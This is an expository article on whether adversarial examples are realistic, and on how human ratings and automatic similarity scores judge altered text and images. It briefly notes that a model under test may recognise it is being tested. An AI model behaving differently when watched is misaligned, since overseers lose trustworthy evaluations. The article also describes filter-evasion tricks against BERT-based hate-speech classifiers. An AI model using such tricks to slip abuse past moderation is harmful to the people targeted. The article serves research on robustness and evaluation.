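# Are adversarial examples realistic? Human judgements of plausibility and the limits of automatic similarity and relevance scores

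## What it means for an adversarial example to be realistic

An adversarial example is an input that someone makes or chooses to cause a machine-learning model to fail, often by altering an ordinary input that the model handles correctly. Security researchers use these inputs to learn how an attacker might get past a spam filter or a face-recognition gate. Others use them to measure how well a model performs on unfamiliar data, or add them to its training set. Researchers usually report the attack success rate as their main result, which is the share of attempts that produce an input the model gets wrong. This rate includes every failure, whether or not the input could occur in real use, so some researchers also ask people to judge the inputs. More often, they compute a score meant to stand in for human judgements.

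*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that changing "film" to "films" in the review line "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." reversed the output of a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. Is this a fair test? Both versions express the same opinion. The plural is a little odd, since the reviewer presumably saw one film, but a person could easily type it. We can't tell from the sentence how often reviewers do type such things.

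### Several properties under one word

The altered review is valid, meaning that people would still give it the original's label. A valid example may still lack naturalness, which is the impression that a person wrote the text or a camera recorded the image. Another attack that Morris and colleagues examined turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction". Most readers would probably still take that as praise, but few would believe that a person chose the word. A text can also be natural but invalid. One attack on a favourable review replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike". The first swap alone leaves a natural sentence but makes it unfavourable, so a classifier that changes its output has made no mistake.

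Recognisability is a weaker requirement than validity. A person must be able to assign the input some label from the task with confidence, though not necessarily the original one. A handwritten 4 altered until it looks like a 9 is therefore recognisable but no longer valid. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, use "validity" to mean recognisability, which can cause confusion. Their example is a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people still recognise as an animal. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), assessors judge recognisability by choosing one of the ten digits or "Not a handwritten digit".

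A change to an input is imperceptible if people cannot tell the altered input from an unaltered one. Small enough changes to an image's pixels meet this standard. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that any change to text is visible, so text attacks aim either for changes that readers tend to overlook or for changes that preserve the meaning.

Whether an input is plausible depends on whether it could occur in real use as well as on how it looks. Even an imperceptible change can therefore be implausible. Riccio and Tonella note that noise tailored to fool a classifier is hard to find in the field unless a camera is broken, so it matters more for security testing than for ordinary testing. By contrast, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign lying on the ground, a change that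 is obvious to everyone but does happen in practice.

### Who is looking

All of these judgements depend on the observer. Morris and colleagues group the constraints on altered text into four types (meaning, grammar, overlap and non-suspicion), and note that a sentence that passes in a small child's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper. The observer may also be on the attacker's side. People watching a pirated boxing match know that someone has cropped the picture to evade a copyright filter, and they don't mind. A security guard or content moderator looks for signs of an attack, but the intended victim of a fraud may not be looking for any.

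The observer is more demanding for software, where an analyst opens the file. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) use "plausibility" narrowly, to mean that an analyst who inspects the object manually must believe it is genuine. Source code, for instance, should look as though a programmer wrote it. They add that this is hard to verify automatically. When an AI system's behavior is tested in simulated conversations, the observer that matters may be the model under test, because it can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

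### How an input looks and how often it occurs

Human raters can judge how a text looks, but adding more raters does not show how common it is. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) makes this distinction for scrambled and misspelt text, which ordinary readers can still decipher but which is not always natural in the sense of being common in large collections such as Wikipedia. Finding out whether "Skip the films" is common requires counting how often it appears in an archive of reviews.

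Adversarial examples that occur in practice can look less convincing than ones made in a laboratory. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 470 people to rate 15 screenshots each, from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". All participants saw some genuine homepages. Half also saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded an automatic detector, some altered in the laboratory and some that criminals had put online. Participants mistook the genuine homepages for phishing 12 to 14 per cent of the time. They recognised 63 per cent of the criminals' evasive pages as phishing, but only 50 to 56 per cent of the pages with three of the four laboratory alterations. The participants knew that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be at home.

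How often attacks occur also affects how much a failure should count. Suppose attackers supply a fraction *p* of a model's inputs, and a hardened version of the model loses *c* points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *g* points on attacked ones. The hardened version is better overall only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *g*). Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which this break-even point was 7.1 per cent for one hardened model under one kind of attack. Nobody can estimate *p* by looking at the images, but Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, argues there that in most cases it is too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

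### Whether realism is needed at all

By 2018, well over fifty papers on defending image classifiers had used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it only within a small distance of the original. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attacker would accept such a restriction. They tie realism to the threat model, which specifies who would supply the input, what they can change and who would see it, and they distinguish five degrees of freedom for the attacker.

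| What the attacker supplies | What people must find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change to a given input | No visible difference from the original | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving change to a given input | The same content, however altered | Pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Something that looks real | Disguise that passes both a camera and the guards |
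| Content-constrained input | The required content or function | Spam; malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The empty first row is the paper's main criticism of the field. Some attackers would benefit from subtlety, but the paper reports finding no real product or service where an attack depended on a change that nobody could detect. Several popular scenarios also require more effort than simpler attacks. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, with no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong.

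Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, make a similar case about text. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and still have the reader understand the insult. They rank evading the filter, keeping the meaning and needing few attempts as an attacker's main goals, with small edits and fluent prose secondary. They built an attack called ROCKET from tricks that people really use, such as putting a space inside a swear word or adding "peace peace peace" at the end. Human annotators scored its altered abusive messages 1.98 out of 2 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 0.35 for those of BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words. ROCKET succeeded on 72 per cent of the messages in one hate-speech collection, with about 19 queries to the classifier per message. It succeeded on only 1.1 and 6.5 per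 cent of messages in two spam collections, so crude tricks did not work generally, even against a BERT classifier.

Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get a better response when they are fluent. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, base their reply on the same point. Hate speech, phishing and fake news are aimed at human readers, so getting past a filter achieves nothing if the reader misses the message or sees through it. In one of their examples, the alterations to a fake news story produced a person named "Donald Hobo". They conclude that invalid or unnatural text is not a relevant threat.

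That seems right about validity, which Chen's group also puts first, but it is too strong about naturalness. An insult with a stray space in it is still an insult, whereas a phishing page depends on the victim noticing nothing wrong. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, participants caught 51 per cent of ordinary phishing pages and 85 per cent of those with added typos, so the kind of edit that is useful to an abusive poster would make a fraudster easier to catch. A new background image, though a much larger visual change, made no significant difference, and only 4 per cent of the comments analysed for those pages mentioned it.

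Many systems have no human observer for an attack to fool. In the opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) argues that nobody can police every input to a system that checks millions of faces, and that assuming a human checker defeats the purpose of automating the job. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, provided that every human judge agreed it was unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle. The image had to be recognisable, but it did not have to be natural, plausible or imperceptibly altered. This standard suits a test of whether a model ever makes a confident mistake, but it doesn't show how often such mistakes would occur in use.

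Realism may matter for training even where it doesn't matter for testing. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained models on unrealistic examples and then attacked them with realistic ones. The training protected a detector of botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers), but had limited or no benefit for text classification and malware detection. The unrealistic examples helped when they moved inputs in the same direction as the realistic attack and about as far, which the malware examples did not. Realistic examples took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to make. For text, the study counted the synonym swaps of an attack called TextFooler as realistic, although Morris and colleagues had found that those swaps often failed to preserve the meaning.

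### The automatic scores

An automatic metric is a score of similarity, relevance, fluency or realism that a computer produces without asking anyone. The main families are these:

- Word overlap counts the words or characters that two texts share, or the edits that turn one into the other. "Film" and "films" are one edit apart.
- Sentence-encoder similarity compares meanings, or tries to. A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, **u**·**v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖). It equals 1 when they point the same way.
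- Relevance scores measure how closely a passage matches a question or topic, as a search engine does when it ranks pages.
- Fluency scores usually rest on perplexity, which rises as a language model assigns lower probability to the words. Grammar checkers count broken rules.
- Pixel distance takes the differences between two images pixel by pixel and combines them, for example as the square root of the sum of their squares. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance that hardly anyone would see.
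- Learned perceptual distance compares the patterns that two images produce inside a neural network, which researchers may first fit to people's judgements of similarity.

Perplexity comes closest to measuring frequency, but it can give odd results. Chen and colleagues found that ROCKET's mangled messages scored as more fluent than the other attacks' messages. They suspect this is because the language model was trained on a lot of informal writing online.

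The plainest reason for using such scores is cost. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) justifies proxies by calling human checks of imperceptibility inefficient and expensive. Human checks would also be too slow to use during an attack. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library, splits an attack on text into four parts. A transformation proposes a change, such as a synonym, and a set of constraints rejects proposals that score too badly. A goal function checks whether the model now fails, and a search method picks what to try next. The metrics are among the constraints, so the attack computes them repeatedly as it searches. On one collection of satirical and genuine news that Chen and colleagues tested, BERT-Attack needed an average of about 5,100 queries per article. A person who spent ten seconds on each variant would need about 14 hours for a single article.

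The practice has continued with newer models. *Q-FAKER* (2025) judges the quality of its altered texts by sentence-encoder similarity, perplexity and added grammatical errors. Sun, Brucker and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuned large language models remain vulnerable to single-word changes. They also use similarity and grammar scores to support the quality of the examples from their attack, *SCALA*.

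An automatic score needs to be more accurate when an attack uses it to select texts during its search than when it only grades finished texts. The search tries thousands of variants and keeps those that pass, so it tends to collect texts that the score overrates. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes the target. A metric can therefore agree well with people on ordinary pairs of sentences and still be unreliable on the texts an attack produces.

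## How human judgements are collected, checked for agreement and compared with a metric

Researchers need to compare an automatic score with human judgements to find out whether it works on the texts an attack produces. Those judgements depend heavily on how the question is worded and on what else the raters see.

### What people are asked

Raters may score a text without seeing the original version. For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers rated reviews on a five-point Likert scale from very unnatural to very natural. Other workers rated the same reviews from very negative to very positive. This method suits questions about naturalness because people ordinarily read a text without an original to compare it with. It doesn't show directly whether an edit changed the meaning.

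Relabelling tests validity by having people do the same task as the model, such as labelling a review positive or negative. The results are easy to interpret but coarse. If an edit turns strong praise into faint praise, the review is still labelled positive, though its rating on a five-point sentiment scale would drop.

Researchers test whether an edit preserves meaning by showing raters the altered text beside the original. Morris and colleagues showed the two in random order, highlighted the characters that differed, and asked raters how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Highlighting ensures that raters judge the edit, but it would spoil a test of naturalness because it points out a change that readers might not have noticed.

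Suspiciousness is the share of people who say a computer altered a text when they must choose between "real" and "computer-altered". Morris and colleagues collected 1,000 such guesses about original sentences from film reviews and 1,000 about altered ones. Raters answered "altered" for 57 per cent of the altered sentences and 18.6 per cent of the originals. Overall they were right 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Their "altered" answers were right 75.4 per cent of the time, but that figure depends on altered sentences making up half the set. If one sentence in a hundred were altered and raters behaved the same way, only 3 per cent of their "altered" answers would be correct.

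Dyrmishi and colleagues' questionnaire combined most of these formats and also asked readers to mark the words they thought a program had replaced. In one part readers could mark as many words as they liked, and in another the questionnaire told them how many had been replaced. The first of these parts appeared only to readers who had already called the text computer-altered, so its results don't represent all readers. Readers can also find replaced words by chance, since someone who marks four words at random in a 20-word sentence with four replacements will find a fifth of the replacements on average.

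Raters can also compare two altered versions with each other. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023), annotators saw two distorted versions of a word without the original. They could prefer either one, call both equally legible or call neither legible. The study used comparisons because annotators tend to be better at them than at assigning absolute values. But a preference for one version doesn't show whether the other was legible at all.

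### Why "how similar?" produces high scores

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, offers a ready-made questionnaire on which people rate the similarity of two sentences from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues advise against using it for attacks that swap words. Their example of a changed meaning is "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?", which keeps seven of the eight words in Shakespeare's line. A rater who judges the wording could reasonably call the two lines similar. Most word-swapping attacks keep most of the words, so they score well on this questionnaire even when the swap changes the meaning.

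Morris and colleagues therefore ask raters how strongly they agree, from 1 to 5, that the meaning was preserved, and they require an average of at least 4. They argue for the new wording but do not report testing both questions on the same texts, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

### Controls

Human ratings need a baseline even when the question is clear. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested a synonym-swapping attack on film reviews and news articles. Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 altered texts of each kind for similarity to the original on a scale from 1 to 5, with five workers per text. As a baseline, workers also rated pairs of identical texts.

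| Average similarity rating | Film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical texts | 4.13 | 4.96 |
| Original and altered text | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Difference | 0.73 | 1.67 |

The attack seems to have damaged both kinds of text about equally if the identical pairs are ignored, but when their scores are used as the baseline, the loss on news is more than twice the loss on film reviews. Meng and Wattenhofer suspect that identical reviews scored below 5 because they were long, averaging 258 words against 43 for the news articles. The scale also contributes, because 5 is the highest score and a careless answer about two identical texts can only be too low.

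Unaltered texts also serve as a baseline for other questions. When workers rated how likely it was that a machine had changed some words in a review, altered reviews averaged 3.14 out of 5 and unaltered ones 2.59. In the relabelling task, the majority label was right for 81 per cent of altered news articles and 90 per cent of the originals, so attributing the full 19 per cent error rate to the attack would roughly double its apparent damage. However, the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that altered texts pass as real. Showing that requires an equivalence test.

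Other controls check the raters themselves. For *RoFT* (2020), a website on which people try to spot machine-written text, researchers paid 200 crowdworkers and included questions that stated which answer to choose. About a quarter of the workers failed, and removing them left 1,848 of 3,244 annotations. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) used a ten-question entry quiz and then one control question in every ten, and dropped workers who scored below 80 per cent.

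At WMT25, the 2025 round of an annual machine-translation competition, every annotator rated the same fixed set of translations, mixed in with their other work. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) cites evidence that this works better than improvised attention checks. That seems plausible, since shared items can reveal careful raters whose standards differ from everyone else's, as well as the inattentive raters a trick question would catch.

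### How far raters agree

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer:

*P*ₒ = items with the same answer / all items

Some of this agreement would occur even if the raters never looked at the texts. Cohen's kappa is an agreement coefficient, meaning a number for how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

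Here *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own mix of answers but assigned them at random. It equals the product of the two raters' shares for each option, summed over all options. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the raters agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose that two raters, A and B, judge 100 texts, and each calls 95 of them natural.

| | B: natural | B: altered | Total |
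|---|---|---|---|
| A: natural | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| A: altered | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 texts, so *P*ₒ is 0.90. Chance agreement, *P*ₑ, is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If they had agreed on 45 natural and 45 altered texts, with the same ten disagreements, *P*ₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

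Real ratings often show high agreement but low kappa. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two raters who agreed on 13 of 14 items. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators of legal summaries gave identical marks on one question 78.6 per cent of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet their kappa was −0.11. If one rater gives the same answer to everything, kappa is zero whatever the other rater does, because observed and expected agreement are equal. This happened in some subsets annotated for *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which therefore reports three measures side by side.

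For two options, Gwet's AC1 replaces kappa's chance term with 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the raters' average share of "natural" answers. In the example this term is 0.095, which gives an AC1 of 0.89. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes the dispute over the two coefficients. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every rating as random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the subjects are nearly all alike. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and so doesn't repair the original estimate.

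Which measure to report depends on the claim. The raters in the example did not agree on a single altered text, so their judgements cannot show which texts look altered, and a kappa near zero correctly reflects this. If the claim is only that most of the texts look natural, the 90 per cent figure is good evidence for it. Publishing the full two-by-two table lets readers check either claim.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, who need not be the same people for every item. It computes chance agreement from all the raters' pooled answers. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be computed when some ratings are missing, and it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *PrivDev* (2026) uses quadratic weights, which on a five-point scale give two raters 0.94 of full credit if they are one point apart and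 no credit if they are at opposite ends. Gwet's AC2 applies the same weights to AC1.

Some studies report a simpler figure, the number of judges who chose the most popular answer. Morris and colleagues had ten judges choose among five possible answers for each pair, and the average was 5.09. This includes agreement by chance, since ten people answering at random would average about 3.8.

### Strict and lenient raters

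Low agreement may come from careless raters or ambiguous texts. It may also come from people who perceive the same things and apply different standards, and a single coefficient cannot separate these causes. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate each rater's standard. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to hate-speech ratings by people and by large language models:

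log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that a rater picks answer *k* over the answer one step milder. It rises with θ, the hatefulness of the comment. It falls with δ, the difficulty of the question, which is higher for genocide than for insults because fewer comments are genocidal. It also falls with α, the rater's severity, which here means how hateful a comment must be before the rater chooses the more hateful answer. The threshold τₖ is specific to the step between the two answers.

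The same model would fit judgements of altered text. If a rater with α = 0 would call a sentence altered 73 per cent of the time, a rater with α = 1 would do so 50 per cent of the time and one with α = 2 only 27 per cent, even if all three rank sentences in the same order. Severity matters most in surveys where each person sees only a few texts, because an attack can then look worse just because more suspicious readers rated it. Random assignment evens out these differences only when there are many readers.

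Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on a scale fixed by human ratings, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. All nine were less severe than the median person, meaning they were more likely to choose the more hateful answers. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (*r* = 0.52). A scale built from the models' ratings alone still ordered comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but that correlation does not show the difference in severity.

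High agreement among the models also hid a fault in how they used the answer options. On a question about violence, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, but the thresholds were out of order, so a stronger answer could have a lower threshold than a milder one. Human raters had also used the five answers on genocide inconsistently, so these had already been cut to two. Some models' ratings changed when the questions came in reverse order.

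### Correlating a metric with the ratings

Researchers usually average the ratings for each text and then correlate the averages with the metric's scores. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the scores and average ratings follow a straight line. To calculate it, researchers multiply each score's difference from the mean score by the matching rating's difference from the mean rating, add the products for all texts, and scale the total to lie between −1 and 1. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks. If there are no ties, Kendall's τ is the proportion of text pairs that the metric and the raters order the same way minus the proportion they order differently.

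The three can disagree completely, as in these invented scores for five altered texts:

| Text | Metric | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 3.9 |
| 5 (garbled) | 0.20 | 1.0 |

Pearson's *r* is 0.99, Spearman's coefficient is 0 and Kendall's τ is −0.2, because the metric separates garbage from the rest but ranks the rest in reverse order. Outliers can also hide a relationship. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 metrics with human ratings in six Indian languages. Removing outliers generally lowered the correlations for the faithfulness of summaries, but it raised the correlation for one sentence encoder by 79 per cent.

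Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) point out in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that Kendall's τ, a rank measure, counts a trivial preference between two near-equal translations as much as a large one. Correlations from different studies are also hard to compare, because *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) found that validation studies differ in their tasks, correlation measures, significance tests and quality of human ratings.

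### How noisy ratings limit the correlation

A perfect metric would not correlate perfectly with imperfect ratings. Classical test theory treats each rating as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the true scores. It follows that

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

A metric that always gives the same text the same score has a reliability of 1, so the highest correlation it can reach is the square root of the ratings' reliability. Averaging more raters raises this limit. If one rater has reliability ρ, the mean of *n* raters has reliability *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). With ρ at 0.36:

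| Raters per text | Reliability of the mean | Highest possible *r* | Observed *r* if the true *r* is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The same metric could therefore look mediocre in one study and good in another purely because of how many people rated each text.

Agreement between two people is too low a ceiling for a metric, though researchers sometimes use it as one. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, simulated 1,000 essays with true scores from 0 to 10 and two very noisy raters. The raters' weighted kappa with each other was 0.48, while a perfect predictor's was 0.80 against their average. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) applies Uto's formulas to fluency ratings from 80 raters. A perfect system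 could reach about 0.99 against their consensus, whereas a single trained rater reached 0.62. A metric can thus match the average judgement better than a typical person does and still fall far short of the achievable maximum.

These formulas assume that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters judge similarity by counting shared words, their ratings will be highly reliable and will correlate strongly with a word-overlap score, but neither the ratings nor the score will measure meaning.

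Reliability also depends on how varied the texts are. Suppose the error variance is 0.5. If the true scores have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.67 and the cap is 0.82. If the texts are so alike that the variance is only 0.1, reliability drops to 0.17 and the cap to 0.41, even though the raters are just as careful. An attack that discards every text below a similarity threshold may narrow the range in this way. Similarly, for summaries, *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score, has a near-zero correlation with human judgements when the systems being compared score close together.

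### Right on average, wrong on single texts

A metric may serve to compare whole attacks or to accept and reject single texts. Success at comparing attacks doesn't guarantee success on single texts. In this invented table, each attack has produced three texts:

| Attack | Mean human ratings | Average | Metric scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.86, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.90 |
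| B | 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.81, 0.85, 0.89 | 0.85 |
| C | 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.76, 0.80, 0.84 | 0.80 |

The average metric scores and average human ratings for the three attacks correlate perfectly, but *r* falls to 0.42 over all nine texts and is −1 within each attack. Filtering by the metric with a threshold of 0.88 would reject the best text in the table, rated 4.5, and keep one rated 2.5. Attacks apply their constraints to single texts, so the correlation between averages is the wrong evidence for choosing a threshold. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* concludes that its automatic scores properly captured similarity and readability because they were consistent with the human results. That comparison was between attack methods, with 50 texts sampled from each, so it supports using the scores to rank methods but doesn't show how accurate they are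 on single texts.

There are also few averages to compare. Kulkarni and colleagues had output from three models for each task and language, so a metric that ranked the models at random would produce the correct order one time in six. At WMT25, raters built on large language models were best at telling which translation system was better. On individual passages, much simpler scores that compare a translation with a human one did better, including chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't have a full explanation.

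Pooling single texts from many sources can also mislead. Dilanni and Deutsch examined a deliberately useless metric that scores a translation from the source text alone. On English-to-German data, its correlation with human ratings was 0.26, higher than the 0.15 of BLEU, a standard word-overlap score. Some passages are harder to translate than others, and the metric's scores reflected that difficulty. When Dilanni and Deutsch compared only translations of the same passage, the correlation was zero. Length could have the same effect in a study of altered texts. Meng and Wattenhofer's workers gave long reviews lower similarity ratings than short news articles even when nothing had changed, so a score that fell with length would appear to predict their judgements. Comparing several altered versions of the same original removes this effect.

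## Machine translation: choosing an overlap score by its fit to human ratings

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, made an early attempt to choose a metric for altered text by correlating several candidates with human ratings. They attacked machine-translation systems, whose errors are harder to count than a sentiment classifier's because a translation can lose a little of its meaning or all of it. A changed translation may also be correct. If an attack turns "he's very friendly" into "he's very adversarial", a good system should translate the two differently.

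Their criterion is that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation. They measure the damage to the translation as the share of its similarity to a human reference translation that the attack removes:

damage = (similarity before the attack − similarity after it) / similarity before the attack

Damage is zero if the translation moves closer to the reference. An attack succeeds if the damage plus the similarity between the original and altered source sentences exceeds 1, which means the translation lost a larger share of its meaning than the source did. In one example, three misspellings in a French sentence about filing lawsuits reduced its English translation to "de plus." The source similarity was 0.81 and the damage 0.84, for a total of 1.65.

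Both terms depend on the similarity score, so Michel and colleagues tested three automatic scores against human ratings.

### Three ways to count overlap

BLEU calculates the fraction of a text's runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words that also appear in a reference. It multiplies the four fractions together, takes the fourth root, and applies a penalty if the text is shorter than the reference. Suppose someone types "nwo" instead of "now" in "The drug is now safe for young children". No run that includes the typo matches the intended sentence, and most of the longer runs include it.

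chrF counts runs of characters instead. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives the standard settings, which ignore spaces and use runs of one to six characters. Precision, *P*, is the average share of the altered text's runs that occur in the reference, and recall, *R*, is the average share of the reference's runs that occur in the altered text. The score gives recall more weight:

chrF = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

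Precision and recall are equal in this example because the two sentences have the same length.

| Length of run | Word runs that match | Character runs that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 32 of 32 |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 28 of 31 |
| 3 | 3 of 6 | 26 of 30 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 24 of 29 |
| 5 | not used | 22 of 28 |
| 6 | not used | 20 of 27 |
| Score | BLEU 0.50 | chrF 0.85 |

One misspelling costs half of the BLEU score but only 15 per cent of the chrF score.

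METEOR also works with words, but it accepts inexact matches. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes four kinds of match. In English, an identical word earns full credit, a synonym 0.8, and a shared stem or a listed paraphrase 0.6. Content words count three times as much as function words such as "the". METEOR combines precision and recall, then lowers the score if the matched words fall into many separate runs, which happens when the word order differs. Denkowski and Lavie tuned these weights to fit human judgements of translations. The synonym and stem lists exist only for some languages, and they don't help with "nwo", which METEOR leaves unmatched.

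### The ratings and the correlations

The attack replaced one, two or three words in a French sentence, choosing the replacements that most increased the translation system's error. One version could use any word. A second could use only the ten words whose vectors, the lists of numbers the system uses to represent words, were closest to the original word's. A third could only misspell the word, usually by swapping two letters inside it. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the first version changed "Pourquoi" to "construisant" ("building"), the second to "interrogez" ("interrogate") and the third to "Puorquoi".

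French speakers rated 900 pairs of original and altered sentences, 300 for each version. English speakers rated 1,200 pairs, each consisting of a reference translation and the system's output for an altered or unaltered sentence. The scale ran from 0, for a completely different meaning or a meaningless sentence, to 5, for essentially the same meaning in two well-formed sentences. A pair with the same meaning but some unnatural expressions scored 4. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if they differed. These are the Pearson correlations between each metric and the ratings:

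| Pairs rated | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English translations (1,200) | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |
| French source sentences (900) | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| – any replacement word (300) | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| – neighbouring words (300) | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| – misspellings (300) | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

chrF fitted the ratings best in every row. Its lead over METEOR was statistically significant for the French sentences but not for the English ones, where METEOR could use its synonym list. chrF also led among sentences with the same number of replaced words. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, takes this as evidence that it does more than count edits. Even so, a correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. Michel and colleagues give no agreement coefficient for the raters, so it is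 unclear how much of the remainder is noise.

The last row of the table shows that chrF did worst on misspellings, so a character-based score may not be the right tool for spelling changes. With 300 pairs in each group, the gap between 0.383 and 0.606 is unlikely to be chance. The scale may explain part of the gap, because if most misspelt sentences scored 4, there was little variation to predict.

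chrF's lead over METEOR seems to come mainly from comparisons between different kinds of change. METEOR nearly equals chrF on both kinds of word replacement and trails by 0.06 on misspellings, but it trails by 0.15 when all 900 pairs are pooled. This is probably because METEOR counts every misspelling as a lost word and so scores the whole group too low. chrF doesn't have this problem, but its scores still don't separate harmless misspellings from confusing ones well.

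### What chrF was then used to show

Michel and colleagues then used chrF to compare the three attacks on French, German and Czech, without collecting more human ratings. On a scale of 0 to 100, average source similarity was 83 to 88 for misspellings, 73 to 78 for neighbouring words and 69 to 74 for unrestricted replacements. Only the misspelling attack consistently met their criterion for success.

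That ranking partly reflects the choice of metric, since swapping two letters leaves most runs of characters intact. They acknowledge this and report that METEOR ranks neighbouring words above misspellings in Czech and German, though not in French. They reply that chrF correlates better with human ratings even on neighbouring words. This supports using chrF to compare neighbouring-word changes with each other, but it doesn't show that chrF compares them fairly with misspellings in languages where nobody rated the sentences.

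Michel and colleagues also used the attacks for training. Systems trained only on misspelt sentences lost less than half a chrF point on ordinary text, and the damage from later misspelling attacks fell by about a third. Training on unrestricted replacements lowered scores on ordinary text by 2 to 3 points and gave no protection against misspellings. They attribute the loss to altered sentences that no longer matched their reference translations. This is some evidence, independent of the source similarity scores, that misspellings preserve meaning better than unrestricted replacements.

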